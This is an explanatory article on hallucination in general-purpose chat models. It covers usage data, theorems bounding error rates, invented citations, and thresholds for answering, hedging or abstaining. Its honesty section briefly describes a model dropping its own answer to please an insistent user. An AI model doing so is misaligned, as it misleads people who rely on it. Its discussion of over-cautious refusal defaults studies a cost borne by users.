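# Truthfulness in general-purpose language models: design choices and evaluation

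## From writing tool to information source

A general-purpose language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Products such as ChatGPT (from OpenAI), Claude (from Anthropic) and Gemini (from Google) let people use such a model through a chat window to tidy a letter, write a story, explain a tax rule or find the year in which a bridge opened. Many people first used these products as writing aids and now also go to them for facts, so the truth of the replies is a practical concern. The main failure is usually called hallucination, which means that a model presents a plausible false statement as fact. Developers can reduce hallucinations through training, testing and product design, but there is usually a trade-off, since a model that answers less often makes fewer mistakes but is also less useful.

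### How a chat model produces text

The core of a chat model is a mathematical function that takes a string of words and returns a probability for every word that could come next (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, *How People Use ChatGPT*, 2025). (Strictly, it works on tokens, chunks of text that average about three-quarters of an English word.) Software picks one word, adds it to the string and repeats this until the reply is complete. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine the probabilities.

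Developers set a model's weights in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts the next word across an enormous corpus of text, and developers adjust the weights to improve its predictions. The resulting model only predicts text, which makes it awkward to use. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, because both patterns occur in ordinary text.

Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant, and Chatterji and colleagues list several methods. Developers can train the model further on questions paired with ideal replies. They can also use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, and have a second model score replies for quality. Where the correct answer is known in advance, a simple function can check the reply against it. Only this last method ties the reward directly to correctness. A scoring model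 that lacks the relevant date may well score a polished paragraph with the wrong date higher than a clumsy one with the right date. Developers also add safety constraints at this stage so that the model avoids harmful replies.

Many products also offer web search. The model writes a query, a search engine returns pages, and the software adds text from those pages to the model's input along with the user's question. The model's weights don't change, and it is still predicting words, but it has better material to predict from. It can still rely on a poor page or misreport what a page says.

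None of this guarantees that fluent text is true. Suppose a user asks for the birth year of a minor local politician, and the model's probabilities are 22% for 1951, 19% for 1948 and 15% for 1953, with the remaining 44% spread thinly over other years. If 1951 is correct and the software draws a year in proportion to these numbers, 78 replies in 100 will contain a wrong year, and they will read as well as the correct ones. The flat spread of probabilities is a sign that the answer may be wrong, but the user sees only the finished sentence. Such errors are most common for facts that appear rarely in the training text.

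### What people ask for

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and had a million registered users within five days. By the end of July 2025, more than 700 million people were using it each week, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports more than a billion users for August 2026.

The most detailed public account of what users type is a working paper by Chatterji and colleagues, published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). The researchers, from OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. They left out users under 18, people who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, logged-out users, deleted conversations and banned accounts.

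No researcher read any of the messages. Software removed personal details, and a language model, GPT-5 mini, then assigned each message to one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. For example, the message "10 more" makes sense only if one knows that the user had just asked for things to do with teenagers. The researchers grouped the 24 categories into seven topics. To check the labels, they ran the same instructions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users had agreed to share, and compared the results with human judgements. The shares are good estimates rather than exact measurements, because the labels concern what a user wanted, which nobody can observe directly.

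Writing fell from 36% of messages in July 2024 to 24% a year later, while seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. The table compares these figures with the newest ones, from version 3.0 of OpenAI Signals, the company's regular data release. That version covers a million consumer messages a month up to September 2026. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) examines the release's 24 spreadsheets, and *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports the share for information.

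| Topic | July 2024 (NBER study) | Mid-2025 (NBER study) | September 2026 (Signals 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% | 24% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | about 29% | about 29% | 28.1% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% | about 20% |
| Technical help | 12% | about 5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2% | just over 7% | 8.8% |

The last column is not exactly comparable with the other two because OpenAI enlarged its sample for version 3.0 and restated the earlier months (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*). In the restated series, writing starts at 34.1% in July 2024, and Southern notes a smaller rise in information seeking than in the earlier data. The apparent drop in information seeking from 24% to about 20% may therefore be partly due to the change of method. The fall in writing is better supported, since it is about the same size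 in both series.

Writing's share of ChatGPT messages fell because other uses grew faster, even as the number of writing messages increased. Chatterji and colleagues count 451 million consumer messages a day in June 2024 and 2,627 million in June 2025. Multiplying these totals by the shares in the table shows that writing messages roughly quadrupled, from about 160 million a day to 630 million. Requests for information grew tenfold, from about 63 million a day to 630 million.

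This evidence has gaps. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals manage, and OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresent business and technical use. Writing was still the largest topic at work in mid-2025, at about 40% of work-related messages, so company accounts may well contain more of it. The mix of uses also differs between products. Chatterji and colleagues put programming at 4.2% of ChatGPT messages and cite a figure of 33% for work-related conversations with Claude. OpenAI is also measuring its own product, but a separate survey found a similar trend. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), the share of people who used AI every week to get information rose from 11% to 24% in a year, passing the 21% who used it to create media.

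OpenAI now describes a move in the other direction, from asking to doing. It classes a message as "asking" if it seeks information or advice, and as "doing" if it requests a piece of work such as an email or a program. It reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as elsewhere. Outside work, however, asking remains the largest category, and Rijo reports that work accounted for only 32.2% of consumer requests in September 2026, down from 51.6% in July 2024. Even at work, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) places information retrieval among the fastest-growing tasks.

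Most users also do not seem to check the answers they get. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that, according to the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of news habits, weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10%, 44% of active users trust the news they get this way, and only 4% regularly click through to the original sources.

User satisfaction is a poor substitute for checking accuracy. Chatterji and colleagues used a classifier to look for signs of satisfaction in the user's next message, and "asking" messages scored higher than "doing" or "expressing" ones. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* cites the growth and high ratings of asking messages as evidence that people value ChatGPT most as an advisor. That may be true, but people who ask for a date usually don't know it, so a confident wrong answer can please them as much as the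 right one.

### Were these models built for writing?

Writing was the largest use of ChatGPT in mid-2024, and fluent prose is the most obvious product of next-word prediction, but OpenAI never presented it as only a writing tool. The company called the first release a "research preview", and its launch announcement described a model that could hold a conversation, answer follow-up questions and admit mistakes. The sample exchanges included fixing a piece of code, explaining Fermat's little theorem and drafting a note to a neighbour. OpenAI was thus inviting factual questions from the first day. It also disclosed the main problem with the answers in the same announcement, warning that the model sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect ones.

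The topic labels also understate how much people rely on the facts being right. Chatterji and colleagues distinguish seeking information, where the answer should be the same for everybody, from practical guidance, which the model adapts to the user. In their example, a runner who asks for the Boston Marathon's qualifying times is seeking information, while one who asks for a training plan to suit their current fitness is seeking guidance. The plan still depends on facts about how quickly a runner can safely add distance, and an error there could injure somebody, whereas a wrong qualifying time mostly causes annoyance. Tutoring made up 36% of practical guidance in the study and how-to advice another 30%. The category also includes health, fitness and self-care, as well as brainstorming, which needs far fewer facts.

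Some writing requests also ask the model for facts. Chatterji and colleagues found that about two-thirds of writing requests ask the model to change text the user has supplied, in which case the user provides most of the facts. However, that share includes a category for arguments and summaries, which OpenAI's data dictionary defines as covering topics the user has not provided. For example, someone who asks for a one-page summary of the causes of the First World War is making a writing request, but the model has to supply many facts to answer it.

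### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Truthfulness means that a model's statements are true. If a user asks when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, "1932" is a truthful answer.

Honesty means that the model says what it believes. Researchers disagree about whether models have beliefs in the human sense, but a workable substitute is the answer a model gives consistently when nobody is pressing it. Suppose a model consistently answers 1923 to a question whose correct answer is 1932. It is being honest when it says 1923, even though it is wrong. If it agrees to 1932 to please a user who insists on that answer, it is being dishonest, even though its reply is true.

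Factuality is agreement with checkable facts. If the year a bridge opened is in the public record, a test can include it. A claim about what the bridge's chief engineer privately thought is also either true or false, but a test of factuality can't score it if no record survives. In practice, tests of truthfulness are mostly tests of factuality, so they don't examine some of what a model says.

Grounding means that a statement is supported by the documents or web pages the model was given or found. If a user uploads a leaflet that misprints 1932 as 1923 and the model repeats the error, its answer is grounded but false. If the model instead gives 1932 and cites the leaflet, its answer is true but ungrounded. The distinction matters most for products with web search, where a link beside a sentence can look like proof.

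These properties need different fixes. Better sources will not stop a model from giving in to a pushy user, and a perfectly honest model will still repeat the errors in its training text.

### Invention in stories and in biographies

A user who asks for a short story about a lighthouse keeper wants the model to invent details such as the keeper's name and past. A model that wrote only what it had evidence for would be useless for this task. Readers of fiction do not take such details as fact, so inventing them deceives nobody and is not a hallucination as defined above.

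Now suppose a user asks for a biography of a living town councillor. The same process can produce a birth year, a degree and a fraud conviction, all worded the way such details usually are. The reader expects a factual account but cannot tell which details are real. The councillor may lose work over an invented conviction, and someone may copy an invented degree into the programme for a public event, which then becomes a second source for the claim.

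Using two separate models, one inventive and one strict, would not remove the need to judge which kind of response a request calls for, because some part of the system would still have to choose between them. A request can also call for both. A historical novel needs invented characters and the correct date for a real siege, and a job application needs lively phrasing but must not claim qualifications that the applicant lacks. A conversation can also pass from one kind to the other in a single message, as when a user who has been enjoying a story about a shipwreck asks whether the ship existed. One model therefore has to be able to invent freely and report strictly, and to recognise from the request and its context which the user wants.

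### Abstention and refusal

Abstention is a reply that gives no answer because the model lacks one, such as "I don't know" or a request for more context. A model abstains if it replies that it has no reliable figure for the height of a village church tower, or if it responds to a question about a chemist called John Smith with "Which one?" A refusal withholds an answer because of a rule or safeguard, whether or not the model has the answer. A model refuses if it finds a private person's home address on a web page and declines to pass it on.

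"I can't help with that" can mean either that the model doesn't know the answer or that it is withholding it. The remedies differ. Web search may turn an abstention about the church tower into an answer, but the address will stay withheld until the developer changes the rule.

Confusing refusals required by a rule with abstentions due to missing knowledge also distorts measurement. Suppose a model leaves 20 of 100 medical questions unanswered, 15 because of a rule against giving doses and 5 because it lacks the answer. An evaluator who counts all 20 as abstentions will conclude that the model recognises gaps in its knowledge four times as often as it does. If the developer later relaxes the rule, the model will answer those 15 questions, and the test will not have shown how many it will get wrong.

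## Find out which questions the model will get wrong

A developer who can predict a model's errors can test the riskiest questions first and decide where the product needs search, a warning or an abstention. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, offer a statistical basis for such predictions. The article appeared in Nature in April 2026, and three of its four authors work or have worked at OpenAI. It shows that pretraining would lead a model to state some falsehoods even if the training text contained none. (It also blames test scores that reward guessing, a matter for the later section on scoring.)

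### From labelling statements to generating them

The argument starts from a set of plausible texts, each of which is either valid or an error. "I don't know" counts as valid. The training text contains only valid texts. The trained model assigns every text a probability, and its generation error, err, is the total probability it assigns to errors.

Now imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text and half are errors picked at random. The task is to label each statement valid or invalid. Any language model can do this, because it already assigns a probability to every text. Let |V| be the number of valid texts and |E| the number of errors. If the model's probability for a statement is above 1/|E|, the label is "valid", and otherwise it is "invalid". The share of wrong labels is err_iiv, where IIV stands for "is it valid". Theorem 1 links the two rates:

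err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

In words, the model's generation error is at least twice its labelling error, minus two corrections. The first, |V|/|E|, is tiny when there are far more wrong responses than right ones. The second, δ, is a kind of miscalibration: the gap between the share of the model's output to which it assigns a probability above a cutoff of 1/|E| and the same share of the training text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because it optimizes the model's predictions, and if the model gave too much total probability to texts above the cutoff, scaling those probabilities down would improve them.

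The factor of two applies to both ways the model can mislabel a statement. First, it may give a false statement a probability above the cutoff. The test includes that statement with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as often. Second, it may give true statements probabilities below the cutoff. Suppose such statements make up 30% of the training text and therefore 15% of the test. A calibrated model also puts about 30% of its own output below the cutoff. True statements can account for only a small part of that, since there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest must be false, so nearly 30% of the model's output is errors, about twice the 15% of the test that it mislabels.

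The bound is nearly exact for a single unknown birthday. Suppose a model has no information about the date and spreads its probability evenly over 365 days. Each date gets 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model labels every date invalid. It is wrong only about the true date, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 50%. With one valid statement, 364 false ones and no calibration gap, the theorem gives a generation error of at least 99.7%. The actual error, 364/365, also rounds to 99.7%.

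Theorem 2 extends the result to models that answer prompts. The error rate becomes an average over the questions people ask, and |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. For yes/no questions, which have only one wrong answer, this ratio is at least 1, so the bound gives no information.

### Facts that appear only once

Theorem 3 covers facts such as birthdays, which, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model can learn. Each question has one correct answer that nobody could work out from the others. The proof is in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, the finished model cannot depend on it, so the proof can treat the true date as if it were drawn at random after training. The model's labels for that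 person's possible dates are then no better than coin tosses, and its labelling error is one half. Doubling this gives a generation error of nearly 100% on unseen facts. A calibrated model's error rate is therefore at least roughly the share of questions whose answers were missing from the training text.

Nobody can count missing facts directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate their share, known as the missing mass. The estimate is the fraction of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once. Suppose ten birthday notices name Ann three times, Bob three times, Cat twice, Dev once and Eve once. If you remove one notice at random, there is a 2 in 10 chance that it names someone absent from the other nine, because only Dev and Eve appear once. The next notice to arrive therefore has roughly a 20% chance of naming somebody new.

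Theorem 3 puts this estimate into the bound. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and the singleton rate sr is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training text, divided by N. The term min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays.

Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. With 100 million training examples about birthdays, 20 million of which give a date found nowhere else, the corrections lower this minimum to 18.0% for a calibrated model. The second term subtracts 0.5 percentage points and the third subtracts 1.5. The theorem also shows that a calibrated model with an error rate of at most 20.1% exists, so the bound is nearly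 exact for large samples. With only a million examples, the third term would grow to 11.8 points and the minimum would fall to 7.7%.

The number of one-off facts indicates how many facts are missing from the training text, not which facts the model gets wrong. The model behind the 20.1% figure has memorised every date in its training text, including the one-offs, and errs only on dates that never appeared there. The figures also assume that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. An app for family historians, whose users mostly ask about obscure people, will probably produce more errors.

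Country capitals, by contrast, appear constantly in training text, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the theorem sets no minimum error rate. In practice, models rarely get them wrong.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had proved a simpler version, without prompts or abstentions. In its example, half of all posts about who ate what, and where, contain a fact found nowhere else, so a calibrated model would invent about half of the such posts it generates. The newer theorem shows that including many "I don't know" replies in the training text isn't enough to remove the problem.

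### Errors that have nothing to do with rarity

The one-off bound is only a minimum, and other causes add more errors. A model can fail on a question with a regular pattern if the way it represents text hides that pattern. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint of the Nature article, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. It answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other assistants gave answers as high as 7. The correct answer is 1. Such models receive the word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and answered correctly.

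Models also get questions wrong because real training text, unlike the text in the theorems, repeats popular mistakes. Lin, Hilton and Evans built TruthfulQA in 2022 to measure this. Its 817 questions invite common misconceptions about science, history, language and other subjects (*aiXamine*, 2025). According to *HalluLens* (2025), the original study found that larger models tended to be less truthful. Post-training has since reduced this kind of error, but a high TruthfulQA score is now weak evidence that a model resists misconceptions. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) showed that a simple classifier could often separate the test's right answers from its wrong ones using six surface features. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) also notes evidence that the questions have leaked into training text.

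A model can be wrong about a fact that appears often in its training data if the fact has since changed. Thousands of pages may name a minister who left office after the model's training ended, and the singleton rate doesn't reflect that change. Kalai and Vempala mention outdated facts only briefly, along with questions that rest on a false premise. Their example is a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". No true continuation exists, but writers seldom break off to say so, so a pretrained model will probably supply names. A real user's mistake is harder to spot, as when someone asks why a scientist turned down a prize she was never offered.

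### Invented references

The one-off account has the most trouble explaining why models invent references to books and articles. Most publications appear in several places, such as the author's web page, library indexes and other reference lists, so few should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala concluded that pretraining gives models no statistical reason to invent such references.

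Language models invent references. In an early test, Walters and Wilder asked for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%, as *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports. Those models are old, but *GhostCite* (2026) found the problem in later ones too. The fabricated share rose from 27.61% of references dated 2000 to 98.75% of those dated 2025. Part of that rise must come from the models' training cutoffs, since a model cannot recall an article published after its training ended.

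Frequency does affect how accurately models give references, but the effect is gradual. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a finding by Niimi that accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of a paper's citation count, so going from 10 citations to 100 would help about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. A split between "once" and "more than once" is too coarse to show this. References also have many parts. If a model gets each of five parts right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, only about 77% of its references will be entirely correct.

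Kalai and colleagues attribute invented references to a poor model, meaning that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. That explanation is plausible, but it was not a prediction. A developer who relied only on the one-off bound would have classed questions about references as safe.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Theorem 1 guarantees errors only for a calibrated model, meaning one with a small δ. Pretrained models are usually calibrated, but post-training can change that. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining. Their counterexample is a system with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers. It replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates, but most people would find little use for it.

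Two models with the same amount of usable knowledge can have very different error rates. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compared two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, that each described 38.80% of the test's subjects correctly. Llama was wrong on 30.00% and Gemma on 58.67%, because Llama abstained far more often.

Several papers still argue that every model must hallucinate. The best known, by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), uses a diagonal argument. Its proof gives no reason to expect errors on the questions people ask, because it defines the right answers to contradict the models. In simplified form, the proof lists all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the right answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question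 wrong. Yet *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the theorem directly to real products and concludes that developers should aim to reduce hallucination because they cannot eliminate it.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, make this objection precise. They accept that there is a version of the truth on which every model errs on infinitely many inputs, but point out that an infinite set of inputs can still have a tiny probability. For example, there are infinitely many questions longer than a million words, but almost nobody asks them. They prove that a suitable training method, given enough good data, can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as one likes. This condition is hard to meet because data on rare facts are scarce.

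Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, considers programs that may decline to answer. No program can say "yes" to every provable statement of arithmetic and "no" to every refutable one, so a program that is never wrong must leave some provable or refutable statements unanswered. This limits coverage, the share of questions the system attempts. Imamura notes that this is a worst-case result and gives no estimate of how often real systems err.

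Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, reach a more pessimistic result without assuming calibration. They show that, in Kalai and Vempala's framework, any model that gives some probability to statements outside its training text will almost certainly hallucinate. Their proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but not for addition, where a model can learn the rule and produce true statements that weren't in its training text. Their model also receives no question and has no special option to abstain. None of these theorems rules out reducing errors by having a model answer fewer questions.

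### Tests of the one-off prediction

Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the main experiment in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They first trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing actors, title, director, genre and year. By changing how often records repeated, they moved the one-off share from 0% to 100%. The share of generated records that were false rose almost linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This slope of one half is compatible with the theory because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

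They then trained four small language models, versions of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. Hallucination again fell as the one-off share fell. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training reduced hallucination by about 40% in the smallest T5 model, apparently by making the model overconfident about facts in its training data. But in the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. The evidence supports the direction of the prediction but doesn't provide a figure that developers could apply to a current assistant. The journal lists Kalai and Vempala, who proposed the theory, as the paper's reviewers.

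*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) suggests that missing facts are often not the main problem in much stronger models. The study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as known if it could also answer four questions about the fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26–34% directly and 11–12% even when they could reason before answering.

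Some of that gap follows from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only after four. Comparing popular and rare facts is safer because the same definitions apply to both. For Gemini 3 Pro, encoding fell only from 99.5% on the most viewed pages to 94.5% on the least viewed, while direct recall of the encoded facts fell from 84.6% to 63.3%. Rarity therefore remains a good warning sign of a wrong answer, even when the model has stored the fact. GPT-5 also recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the source text, but only 74% when it reversed that order. Reasoning before answering shrank this gap from 9 points to 2. These facts come from an encyclopedia, so the share of facts missing from the model is probably higher for local news or company records.

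### Sort the product's questions by risk

The theory and the tests suggest a short procedure.

1. Collect several hundred real or expected questions in the users' own words.
2. Set aside those with a false premise, and those whose answer may have changed since the model's training ended.
3. Set aside requests for references, quotations and exact identifiers, as well as tasks such as counting letters.
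4. Sort the rest by how widely public text repeats the answer. Views of the relevant Wikipedia page are a rough guide. Ten copies of one press release should count once, because developers usually remove duplicates from training text. Mark questions that reverse the usual order, such as asking which band first played at a certain club.
5. Test a sample from each group with web search switched off. Use open questions, because Calderon and colleagues found that models can often pick out an answer from a list that they fail to produce unaided.

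Suppose a museum sorts 1,000 visitor questions and tests 50 from each group, with these invented results:

| Group | Example | Questions | Wrong out of 50 | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely repeated facts | When did Rembrandt die? | 600 | 1 | 12 |
| Rare facts | Who taught this local engraver? | 200 | 15 | 60 |
| Facts that may have changed | Who is the museum's director? | 80 | 15 | 24 |
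| References | Which articles discuss this vase? | 70 | 20 | 28 |
| False premises | Why did Vermeer move to Paris? | 50 | 10 | 10 |

The model would get about 134 questions wrong, or 13.4%. Rare facts make up a fifth of the questions but 45% of the expected errors, so the museum should start there when adding search or encouraging the model to abstain. The estimate for widely repeated facts is uncertain, because one error in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, which would mean 60 errors in that group instead of 12. The museum should test a few hundred more of these easy questions before it treats them as safe.

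## Decide when the model should answer, hedge or say it does not know

The museum in the last example knows which questions its model tends to get wrong, but not how likely an error must be before "I don't know" becomes the better reply. That depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right one does. A developer who puts a number on this comparison can use simple algebra to find the probability of error above which the model should not answer.

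### The threshold for answering

Give a correct answer a score of 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, so that L is the cost of an error measured in correct answers. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × L

Abstaining scores 0, so the model should answer only when this expression is positive, which happens when

p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the correctness threshold, t. If errors do no harm (L = 0), the threshold is 0 and the model should always guess. If an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good (L = 1), the threshold is 50%. It rises to 75% for L = 3 and to 90% for L = 9. Solving for L gives L = t/(1 − t), so a developer who insists on 99% certainty is assuming that one error does as much harm as 99 correct answers do good.

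C. K. Chow published the general form of this rule in 1970 for machines that recognise patterns, such as printed characters, and may reject one they can't read. Under Chow's rule, the machine rejects an item when the probability of its most likely label falls below a threshold set by the penalties for errors and rejections. If the probabilities are right, no other rule that rejects the same share of items makes fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues, who credit Chow for the idea of penalising errors, describe an equivalent scheme in which a correct answer earns 1, an error 0 and an abstention t. They find this version easier to explain: if abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should guess only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

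Suppose a user asks ten questions, and the model's chances of answering them correctly are 99%, 97%, 93%, 88%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 25% and 5%. The first might be the capital of Australia and the last the height of a village church tower. Adding up the probabilities for the questions it answers gives these averages:

| Cost of an error (L) | Threshold (t) | Answered | Expected correct | Expected wrong | Score | Score if it answers all ten |
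|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 | 6.62 | 3.38 | 6.62 | 6.62 |
| 1 | 50% | 7 | 5.87 | 1.13 | 4.74 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 75% | 5 | 4.57 | 0.43 | 3.28 | −3.52 |
| 9 | 90% | 3 | 2.89 | 0.11 | 1.90 | −23.80 |

As the threshold rises, coverage falls from 100% to 30%, and the error rate falls from 33.8% to 1.1%. Each further reduction in errors loses more correct answers per error avoided. Raising the threshold from 0 to 50% loses one correct answer for every three errors avoided. Raising it from 75% to 90% loses more than five correct answers for every error avoided, because the model would have correctly answered most of the questions in that range.

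This assumes the model's probabilities are accurate. If a model is right only 70% of the time when its estimate is 95%, the estimate will still clear the 90% threshold, and at L = 9 the model will lose an average of 2 points on each such answer.

### When a hedge is worth more than silence

A model can also hedge, as in "I think it opened in 1932, but I'm not certain." Suppose that L = 3, that a hedged correct answer scores 0.8 because the user has to check it, and that a hedged error loses only 1 point because the warning leads some users to catch it. Hedging then scores better than abstaining when 0.8p is greater than 1 − p, which is when p is above 56%. A plain answer scores better than a hedged one when p is above 91%. On the ten questions, the model would answer three plainly, hedge four and abstain on three, and its expected score would rise from 3.28 to 3.92.

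The gain disappears if users ignore the warning. A hedged error then does as much harm as a plain one, and the model should have abstained on the two questions it had a 60% and a 70% chance of getting right. Kalai and colleagues therefore think it is better in many applications to withhold doubtful answers, particularly from people who ignore warnings.

Looking the answer up is often better than hedging or abstaining. At L = 3, a model with a 60% chance of being right should abstain and score 0. If a web search raises that chance to 95%, answering has an expected score of 0.8, so the model should search unless the delay and expense outweigh that gain.

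### Users rarely state what an error would cost

A program that reads postcodes does one job, so its owner can work out how much harm a misread digit does. A general-purpose model may write a slogan and look up a drug dose within a minute, and a mistake in the dose could do much more harm. The values of L below are invented, but the differences between them are realistic.

| Request | What a bad answer does | L | Threshold |
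|---|---|---|---|
| A slogan for a bakery | The user asks for another | 0 | 0% |
| A date for a school essay | The pupil loses a mark | 1 | 50% |
| The dose of a drug | A patient may come to harm | 99 | 99% |
| A lift's load limit | People may overload the lift | 999 | 99.9% |

Even these labels are too simple. A slogan that includes "baking since 1890" makes a factual claim, and the bakery may have to defend it. The direction of an error can also matter. Suppose the model gives a 70% chance that a lift can carry 630 kg and a 30% chance that its limit is 450 kg. The higher figure is more probable but dangerous if wrong, while the lower one at worst causes an extra trip. A single penalty for all errors can't represent that difference. A good reply tells the user to stay under 450 kg until they have read the plate in the lift. This advice is useful and doesn't claim that 450 kg is the limit.

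The same question can carry very different stakes depending on who asks it. "How much paracetamol can an adult take in a day?" may come from a quiz writer, a novelist or somebody with liver disease who is about to take some. Kalai and colleagues observe that users rarely say how confident the model should be before it answers. The developer has to get that information some other way or do without it.

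### Five ways to set the threshold

The simplest option is one cautious default for everybody. It is easy to explain and test, and it protects users who don't realise that a question is risky, but it also makes the model withhold many answers unnecessarily. Suppose each task consists of the ten questions above, and a correct answer is worth the same in every task. A 90% threshold loses 1.96 points per task when L is really 1, and a 50% threshold loses 6.20 points per task when L is really 9. On average, the 50% threshold does better if fewer than about 24% of tasks are of the riskier kind. However, its losses fall on the few people with most to lose.

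A model could instead infer the stakes from context, which requires nothing extra from the user. For example, a question about paracetamol deserves more care after a description of symptoms than in a list of trivia. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI already does something similar for emotional safety by detecting signs of acute distress and routing those parts of a conversation to a model that handles them well. However, distress often shows in what people write, whereas a person copying a dose onto a medicine chart may type only the name of the drug. Inference also fails without anybody noticing, and it is hard to test because evaluators first have to agree on how serious each error would be.

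Instead of guessing what the user needs, the model can ask, though this interrupts the user. It should ask about the purpose, such as "Is this for a quiz, or is someone taking it?", because few people could name a suitable probability. In its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. If somebody asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should assume New York, say so and mention that there are other Rochesters. If somebody sends a blurred photograph of a pill bottle, it should ask for the name on the label rather than say "I can't answer that" or guess that the pills are ibuprofen.

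Operators, the companies that build their own products on a model, can also set the threshold. A hospital knows far more about its users and its legal duties than the model can infer from one message. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reports that since 24 November 2026 OpenAI has offered developers healthcare configurations that can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and return findings with citations. An operator setting is still coarse, because one hospital app may serve both a pharmacist and a visitor looking for the car park. The operator may also prefer a livelier product, and a general chat app has no specialised operator to set the threshold.

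Separate modes let users choose for themselves. OpenAI introduced a control for thinking time in September 2025, and had earlier recommended its slower o3-pro model for hard questions "where reliability matters more than speed". Modes make the tradeoff visible, but many people will never change the default, and those who most need caution may not know they need it. Extra reasoning, like a medical search index, also makes an answer more likely to be right without changing how sure the model must be before it answers, so a model in slow mode could still guess.

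A sensible general product would probably combine these approaches. It could start with a moderate default threshold, raise it when the subject or conversation suggests danger, and ask what the user needs the information for when that would change the reply. Operators could raise the threshold for their own field, but not lower it for questions about health or physical safety.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

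In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. As a rule of thumb, the model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does. It should be more explicit when it is less sure and when an error could cost money or cause injury.

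OpenAI also wants the model to express uncertainty in ordinary phrases and to give percentages only when someone asks for them. The model should say "I don't know" when it has no leading guess, and "I think" when it has a guess that could easily be wrong. It should round uncertain quantities, so it can say that "over 100 species" of large animals died out in the last ice age, but not "127 species". OpenAI's examples discourage giving up too early. For a difficult mathematics problem, OpenAI classes both "This question is too hard for me" and a confident wrong solution as violations, but an honest report of several failed attempts as only a minor issue.

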